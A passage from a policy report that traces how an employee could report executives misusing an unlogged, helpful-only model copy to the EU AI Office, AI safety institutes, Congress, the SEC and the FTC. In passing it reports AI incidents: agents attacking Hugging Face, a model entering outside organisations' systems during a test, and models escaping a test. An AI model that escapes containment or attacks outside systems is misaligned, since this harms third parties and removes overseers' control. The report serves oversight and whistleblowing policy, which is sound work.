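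| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Examine the private copy and the computers that host it |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require logging and tighter access, or keep the model off the EU market |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish the company for a breach or for refusing to cooperate |

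The Commission can evaluate a model if a company's documents don't settle the matter, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about a systemic risk. The procedural rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let officials request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging that would track what they look at. That would stop the three executives from following the examination, although the examiners should copy the existing records before anyone changes a setting.

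Another clause of the same rules might help the engineer more. It lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The clause's example is keeping a model off the market, but it doesn't exclude other measures, so the Commission could try to order a company to preserve its records.

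The fines are far larger than California's. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and a fine would come much too late to stop the misuse.

A law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It left model providers' duties unchanged but added powers over some AI systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. PPC Land lists inspections, sealing and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. In EU competition cases, sealing means closing off offices or records while inspectors work, which is what the engineer needs. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, describes the new powers as also applying to model providers. Either way, the powers would be hard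 to use against a private tool in an American data centre, because the Act covers a company's own use of an AI system only if that use takes place in the EU.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, and those with the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk.

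*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He had reason to warn them, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during a test.

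*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed Euronews' report that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that requests had gone out, but named no companies. She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The August requests had covered almost the same subjects, so those may be the ones OpenAI and Anthropic received.

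The Commission has moved quickly for a new regulator, but so far it is only known to have asked questions. That doesn't show how it would handle a company that lied in its answers.

### Does the Act cover a model used only inside the company?

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until the company retires it. According to Soares, the Commission acted consistently with this view when it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service where programmers share code.

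The lawyers who doubt this can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. He sees no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply before then. Kwon and Casper had already listed unclear scope among the gaps that can let internal systems escape regulation.

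Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has enough legal power and mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. But when he listed the office's powers for Soares, he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether the office could act on models that haven't been placed on that market.

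The research exemption doesn't fit the engineer's case very well, because executives who look for leverage over a senator are not doing research, development or prototyping. They could say that they were confidentially testing the model's capacity for influence operations, which would be both an innocent explanation and a legal defence, but the missing logs would count against both.

The engineer's lawyer could also cite recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Searching for an official's debts plainly affects his rights. But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, and losing this exemption would not by itself place the model on the market.

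The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe. If the executives' copy comes from a model due for release there next month, the company will soon have to show that it managed the risks from the start of training, including the weeks when three people used it without logs. If the company never releases the model, or releases it only in America, the reading is much weaker. The engineer should find out which case is likely before she writes to Brussels.

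### Which systemic risk comes closest

Signatories of the Code of Practice must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kodama and Chen put the EU law's computing threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The EU law could therefore cover smaller models that are exempt from much of the California law.

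Harmful manipulation is the closest match. The code's definition covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and it mentions "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. A senator and a regulator both fit that description. A model that works out which debt would frighten which official is doing personalised targeting, though the company could object that blackmail works through fear rather than persuasion.

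Cyber offence would be relevant if the model broke into a bank to find those debts, but the code addresses large-scale attacks, and the engineer has seen no sign of one. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the three executives seem to direct theirs without difficulty. A hidden loyalty would come closer to qualifying, as it would under SB 53, but she has no evidence of one.

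The company's lawyers could also object on geographical grounds. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, and pressure on one American senator may have no such impact. The engineer would have a stronger case if one of the folders belonged to a European official.

She also has an argument that doesn't depend on the victims, because the code requires signatories to protect their models against insider threats as well as outside attackers. An unlogged copy that belongs to no project suggests that those protections failed or that the people in charge of them exempted themselves. The company might answer that the rule concerns theft of the weights and that nobody stole anything, but a regulator could still reasonably ask who approved the copy.

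### Staff in Brussels, servers in America

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 36 would struggle to watch more than 30 providers closely, but a handful of competent people would be enough to understand the engineer's report. They would know why developers keep helpful-only models, because the Code of Practice says that evaluators may need access to them.

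The office can also call on outside experts, provided they are independent of the company. The Scientific Panel is less useful for an urgent, secret matter. Its alerts need a simple majority of members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so a confidential accusation would have to go before the whole panel. The panel's special meeting on 9 October dealt with models that escape control, as the European Commission notes, not with executives who misuse them.

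Distance is a bigger obstacle than staffing. Commission officials cannot search an office or seize a computer in San Francisco, so they rely on the company's wish to keep its European customers and avoid a large fine. This works well when the company as a whole decides how to respond, but if a few executives who fear prison control the response, they may prefer to let the company pay the fine.

The Commission's most severe orders also do not address the harm, because the executives could keep using their copy of the model in California even if the Commission banned it from the European market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told Soares that a provider can tell regulators it has shut down one model and is using another. In the engineer's case, the Commission would have to demand changes to the company's internal controls and then send someone to check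 them.

### The engineer writes to Brussels

The engineer uses the whistleblower tool on a Monday and may wait until Wednesday of the following week for an acknowledgement. She reports that a provider keeps an unlogged, helpful-only copy of a model it plans to release in Europe, and that this appears to break its promises on insider threats. She asks the officials not to contact the company before they have spoken to her.

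The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. Dialogue is a sensible way to settle whether a risk assessment is thorough enough. But when an employee has accused executives of misusing a model, the company's representatives in that dialogue would work for the people accused.

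The office could conceal her report by asking all the largest providers for a list of internal models that run without logs. It has already sent similar questions to more than 30 providers, so the request would look routine. Somebody other than the three executives would probably have to compile her company's answer, but the executives would have until the deadline to delete the copy or invent an approval for it.

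The AI Office could help more if someone in California secured the records first. Its officials could tell Attorney General Bonta's investigators which access lists and settings to copy, then judge whether a real test would have left so few records. They would need the engineer's consent to share anything that identifies her, so her lawyer's first message should give consent to share it with the Attorney General's office only.

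## Government AI safety institutes and Congress

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. Staff at either institute would know why developers keep helpful-only models and why missing logs are odd, but neither institute can order a company to do anything. Congressional committees can demand records and testimony, though few of their staff could read an access log.

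### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so it has no legal powers over companies. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its budget appears to be about $80 million a year, since *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the American centre's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of AISI's.

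Companies give AISI access voluntarily. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. If a company withdrew, ministers could protest or threaten legislation, but AISI could not fine the company or take it to court.

Under British whistleblowing law, workers can most easily report outside their company to a "prescribed person", meaning a person or body on an official list. The list includes the data-protection regulator and members of the House of Commons, but by the end of 2025 ministers had not added AISI. A worker who reports to a body that isn't on the list must meet extra conditions: she must not be acting for personal gain, going to that body must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she must have a good reason for not relying on her employer, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation.

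The engineer could probably meet these conditions if she worked in London, but she wouldn't be sure until a tribunal ruled. Telling a listed body would be safer if its remit covered the matter. The data-protection regulator might qualify, because somebody seems to have been searching for an official's debts.

### The American centre

The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and no act of Congress establishes it. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

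According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), one of the centre's directors, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that nobody gave a reason. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its findings about models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

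Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection might bring it more money and attention. The engineer therefore can't tell who would read her report.

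### What voluntary testing can reveal

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with AI companies. Axios reported that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to conduct related research. As in Britain, a company that withdrew would lose some goodwill but face no penalty.

A June executive order created another voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities. It asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the testing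 framework it finalised in August.

These testing agreements help officials find out what a model can do, but the engineer is concerned about who has been using one. The executives' private copy may be identical to a version the company would willingly lend to testers, in which case even an excellent test would not reveal the misuse. The evidence is in the company's records, and an agreement to test models doesn't obviously entitle anyone to see those.

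### A protected report to a body that cannot act

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns "a federal authority" about a catastrophic risk. The act does not specify which bodies count, but CAISI probably qualifies because it is part of a federal department. LawAI points out, however, that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore be legally protected for reporting a risk to CAISI even though CAISI could not act on the report.

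The engineer suspects a crime, though, and the FBI can investigate the blackmail of a senator and ask a judge for a search warrant. When reporters asked Trump about guardrails in September, he named the Justice Department and the FBI as bodies that could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

Federal law also makes it a crime to retaliate against someone, including by interfering with her job, for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a possible federal offence. This protection applies even if she isn't a covered employee, or an employee at all. If she wants to approach a federal body, the FBI is a better choice than CAISI. Its agents might still find her evidence too weak, and they would need a technical expert to help them judge it.

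### Three things an institute could do for the engineer

Neither institute is known to have a procedure for reports from company staff. If AIWI was right that the EU's whistleblower tool was the world's first, neither had one in November 2025. The engineer would have to write to a general address or contact a tester she had met through work.

An official who takes the employee's warning seriously can help most by referring it to investigators, especially if the official also tells them which records to copy and how quickly someone could delete them. Investigators are more likely to ask for a warrant if a government expert, and not only the employee, tells them that missing logs are suspicious.

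The official could also brief a minister in London or the Commerce Secretary in Washington. Senior politicians can reach a chief executive by phone within the hour, but in this case that call would warn the person the employee has accused. A briefing would help only if the politician agreed to say nothing until investigators had the records.

Finally, the institute could ask the company for access. It should request a list of every internal version with reduced safeguards, because testers have ordinary reasons to want one and the request would therefore help protect the engineer. The company could lawfully refuse. Knowingly giving a federal agency a false list could be a crime, and that risk might deter whoever compiles the list more than it deters the three executives.

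### Secrets from staff and goodwill from companies

An institute that acts on employees' tips risks losing access to companies' models, as OpenAI's reported hint about METR's access suggests. A government institute is harder to shut out than a nonprofit, because AI companies want contracts and favourable laws from the government. But testers who want access to future models still have a reason to treat an employee's accusation as outside their role.

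Legal powers would remove some of that pressure, since an institute that could demand access would not need companies' goodwill to get it. But companies might then route every conversation through lawyers, and testers would lose what engineers now tell them informally. The use of these powers would also be only as independent as the people directing it, which is a serious objection while CAISI's staff answer to the White House.

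Powers would not give CAISI reliable measurements either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that CAISI would develop its evaluation methods with the companies it measures. It adds that the framework's whistleblower provisions rely on the undefined term "severe risk". Employees would have to guess whether the law covered what they had seen, as they do under SB 53.

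It would probably be better for a separate office to receive reports and have the power to secure records, and for the institute to lend it experts. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide the Institute for Law & AI wrote before SB 53 passed, recommends a hotline or a designated office. Employees would then have an obvious place to go, and companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets. The guide suggests giving the role to whichever agency collects reports from frontier developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

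### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

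*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies later agreed to dates. They negotiated these with a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these commitments gives CAISI a task.

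An external auditor could help the engineer, because auditors routinely ask for lists of systems and the people who can use them. But the company hires the auditor, and the audit has no deadline. An engineer at Meta might also have doubts about the White House's role. Duball relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg circulated the first version of the commitments and started the process. This doesn't mean officials would protect Zuckerberg, but it is a reason to take an accusation against him somewhere other than the White House.

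### Subpoenas and hearings in Congress

Congressional committees can subpoena a company's records and its executives, and destroying documents to obstruct their inquiries is a crime. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas, so an employee would need to persuade a committee's chair or a majority of its members. More people would then know about the warning before anyone secured the evidence.

A company that resists a subpoena can delay a congressional committee for months. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, for records of how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. He refused, the Senate sued, and ten months after the subpoena a federal judge ordered him to comply.

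Hearings are quicker to arrange, but they are usually public. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Senators could hardly have learned this from outside the company. But Saunders testified after he had left, and a hearing cannot make a company change its access controls.

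Some members of Congress know the subject well. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind several of the pending AI bills, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Others could ask CAISI for help, if the White House let CAISI's staff answer.

One of the engineer's folders is labeled with a senator's surname. That senator has a stronger reason than anyone else in Congress to want an investigation, but the executives may already have leverage over him. Her lawyer should start with committee staff who don't work for him, and should let investigators decide when to tell him.

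### Whether the law protects telling a member

No general federal law protects a private employee who tells a member of Congress about her employer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules to a member or committee of Congress. It doesn't list blackmail or bribery, so the engineer would need evidence that the executives had also deceived shareholders.

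California's section 1102.5 may be more useful. As LawAI notes, it protects an employee who reports lawbreaking to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A committee that has opened an inquiry should qualify. The law less clearly covers a first conversation with one senator's aide, though that is the most likely way for an inquiry to start. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, but that protection doesn't cover the employee who gave them the information.

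### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would mainly protect the person who gives the warning. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call it the strongest proposal because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law. Koch runs AIWI, which campaigns for such protections. The bill suits the engineer better than SB 53 does, because secret leverage over a senator and a regulator is plausibly a danger to national security and she would not have to predict 50 casualties.

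In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought attaching the proposal to the defence bill gave it its best chance of a vote. Neither version would give any office the power to act on what an employee reports.

Other bills concern the body that would receive the warning. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would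 need. Permanent status would make CAISI harder for an administration to reshape, but a larger budget would not give it the power to demand anyone's logs.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act combines a permanent CAISI with whistleblower protections, safety rules for frontier models and a three-year suspension of state AI laws. In July Obernolte introduced some of its rules in a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). These duties could give an employee something specific to report, such as a false statement to an auditor, but would not by themselves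 give anyone the power to freeze three executives' accounts.

| Measure | Latest reported step | What it would change for an employee |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the Senate, May 2025 | Protects her; no new recipient |
| Defence bill amendment | Offered in June 2026; still awaiting a vote in August | Protects her, including as a contractor; no new recipient |
| Bill to put CAISI into law | House committee approved it, June 2026 | Makes a possible recipient permanent |
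| Great American AI Act | Published as a draft, June 2026 | Protects her and makes CAISI permanent, but suspends state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026; supporters sought a committee vote in September | Creates duties whose breach she could report |
| Senate draft on unsafe models | Reported in September 2026 | Gives the federal government power to block a model |

Only the Senate draft would clearly create a federal recipient for employees' warnings that has power over a model. But that power might not cover a copy that executives never meant to release. Legislators would have to add a power to inspect internal use and preserve records of it.

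Congress has moved slowly. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

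Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' victory in the midterms will change who chairs committees and can issue subpoenas. If the engineer goes to Congress in December, her lawyer should approach the committee's senior members from both parties, so that the inquiry does not end with the chair's term.

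## The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules on what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rules on what they tell consumers. Neither has a mandate to regulate AI, but both can subpoena a frontier developer that may have lied, without new legislation from Congress. An employee who can't show a catastrophic risk under SB 53 might be able to show that an executive made a false statement about how the company controls its models.

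### How the SEC's whistleblower programme works

Congress set up the programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. The SEC pays people who volunteer original information that leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. An award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, so if the SEC collected $20 million from the engineer's company, she would receive between $2 million and $6 million. By mid-2025 the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

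The engineer can file anonymously if a lawyer submits the tip for her. She signs a statement under penalty of perjury and the lawyer keeps it. She doesn't have to give the SEC her name until it is ready to pay an award. Once she has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to her without the permission of her employer's lawyers. They could learn from her which access records to request before anyone at the company hears of an inquiry. The colleague who can confirm the private copy could file with her. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes joint whistleblowers who exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project and shared more than $4.5 million.

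Filing also affects her protection from retaliation. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company fired him before he reported them to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The ruling probably contributed to that year's record number of tips, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018). The report must also be in writing and come before the retaliation. If the engineer is fired after talking to a director, it is too late to file a tip and gain this protection. An employee who qualifies can sue directly in federal court for reinstatement and double her lost pay.

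The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The engineer's confidentiality agreement therefore can't lawfully stop her from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, but the rule doesn't cover a conversation with a journalist.

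### Tips, awards and delays

In the year to 30 September 2026, the SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. It made 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. A few large payments account for much of the increase. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted 18 awards worth at least $80 million by early August, including one of more than $50 million and another of about $20 million.

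An employee can't count on an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips, though two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. That year it granted awards to 48 people and refused 275. It has also been bringing fewer cases, with 235 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 303 the year before (SEC, 2026). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such counts are a poor measure of success. Two-thirds of the standalone cases included charges against an individual, which is mildly encouraging for an employee accusing three executives.

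The procedure alone makes the time from tip to award long, though the SEC's 2025 report doesn't give an average. The SEC has to investigate and then win or settle the case. Once it posts a notice of the outcome, the whistleblower has 90 days to apply, and staff make a preliminary recommendation before the commissioners decide. Successful applicants may then have to wait for the money. One who qualified in 2025 received nothing at first because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

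A delay at the start would be worse for the engineer. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the enforcement director's power to authorise subpoenas, so staff who believed her would first need the commissioners to vote for one. Staff can still act on a fraud in progress. The SEC paid about $2 million to one person whose tip prompted an investigation and helped to stop an ongoing fraud, though it didn't state in its report how long that took.

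### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a seven-page letter that anonymous whistleblowers had sent to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, and alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements broke Rule 21F-17. According to the letter, staff had to waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

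These allegations went further than the scandal two months earlier, which was mainly about OpenAI's threat to take vested equity from former staff who criticised it. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every agreement with a nondisclosure clause, tell current and former staff about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for details of the agreements.

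Outsiders don't know whether the SEC opened an investigation into OpenAI, since it seldom confirms one. In September 2024 it settled with seven other companies over similar clauses. Gibson Dunn found no cases under the whistleblower rules in fiscal 2025 and one in the first half of 2026, against a footwear retailer that paid $148,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using much the same clause, so the lack of a public case against it doesn't mean that the SEC thinks such clauses are lawful. Perhaps OpenAI's changes satisfied the SEC's staff, the evidence was weak, or the agency's new leadership had other priorities. It is also unclear how many employees signed the disputed clauses.

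### What changes when an AI company goes public

Even a private company breaks the law if it lies to the investors who buy its shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the company had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable, unless they can show they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. An outside director who ignores the engineer's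 warning just before a share sale risks his own money, even at a company like Anthropic, where the founders can outvote public shareholders on most matters.

When an AI company goes public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also applies, and it covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it can protect someone who has told only her boss. She has 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department, and she can move the case to federal court if the department hasn't decided it within 180 days of her complaint. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee must prove that her report contributed to her employer's action against her, but not that the employer meant to punish her.

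Sarbanes-Oxley's protection normally starts when a company's registration takes effect, not when the company files it. For about three weeks after Anthropic filed, its directors had a strong personal reason to listen to a warning, but an employee who warned only them might have had no federal protection. She could have gained that protection by reporting to the SEC first.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires a public company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to have a procedure for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting and auditing. The committee can hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense. Its members must be independent, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply fully. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, which Anthropic used to put its president on the nominating committee, doesn't remove this requirement.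 The engineer would have a way to reach directors who have their own budget, which most anonymous channels at AI companies don't clearly offer. The committee may let the company's compliance staff open the complaints, so she should still find out who does.

She could describe the private copy of the model as an accounting matter, though it isn't obviously one, because three executives seem to be using expensive chips for private ends. SEC rules have long required public companies to disclose a top executive's personal benefits once they reach $10,000 a year, and an accountant could use the usage meters to put a price on five weeks of computing. This is a small charge to bring against suspected blackmailers, but audit committees are used to asking who paid for a chief executive's flights and would know how to ask the same about computing.

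### A disclosure theory for the engineer's case

Suppose the engineer's company went public two weeks ago, when the private copy was already three weeks old. Her lawyer has to find a statement that the copy made false. The table lists three such statements the company might have made to investors.

| Statement to investors | Why it may be false | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs all internal use of its strongest models | Three accounts used one without logs | This was an approved exception to a general policy |
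| Insiders could misuse the company's models | Insiders were already doing so | The executives were running a confidential test |
| The chief executive received no personal benefits beyond those listed | He used the company's chips for private ends | The use was for business, or fell outside the year the statement covers |

The second statement has the best precedent. Facebook told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that a researcher had passed such data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The SEC charged that Facebook had presented a real event as a hypothetical risk, and the company paid $100 million to settle in 2019, about four years after it discovered the misuse.

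The false statement also has to be material, which means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its magnitude. If the chief executive is blackmailing a regulator, the company could lose him, its government contracts and perhaps its permission to sell some products. To use invented numbers, suppose an investor puts the chance of this at 5% and expects it to wipe out a tenth of the value of a $500 billion company. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so a suspicion that falls well short of proof can still matter to shareholders.

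The calculation depends on the two folders and the crash report. Without them, the engineer has found an unlogged copy of a model, and few investors would sell their shares over that. Even the folders and the report only let her infer blackmail, and the company can answer that a test of influence operations would produce the same folders.

The theory also fails if the company never made a specific enough statement. Courts generally treat a claim to "take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, so an executive who has said nothing about internal monitoring doesn't violate it just by concealing the copy. Her lawyer should read the company's filings before approaching the SEC. If nothing in them is false, the SEC is probably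 the wrong recipient.

If a company's statement to investors is false, the SEC could eventually ask a court to fine the chief executive and bar him from running any public company. The ban would suit leadership misuse unusually well, but it would normally come at the end of a case. Until then, the SEC would mostly ask the company for documents, and it can't search an office. The enforcement division hired technologists and data specialists in 2026, so its staff may be able to interpret an access log. But they would be looking for a lie to investors and might not act quickly to stop leaders from misusing a model.

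### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC can act on a falsehood even if it harms no shareholder, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury.

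The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. In each, the FTC used more than 50 pages to request documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

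On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to go public, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

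The FTC's investigation is mainly about models that escaped or attacked websites, but it could help the engineer. The FTC has already asked two companies about their safeguards, so it could ask about unlogged internal copies without revealing a complaint, as the AI Office could. If she works at Anthropic, FTC staff could ask an executive about them under oath.

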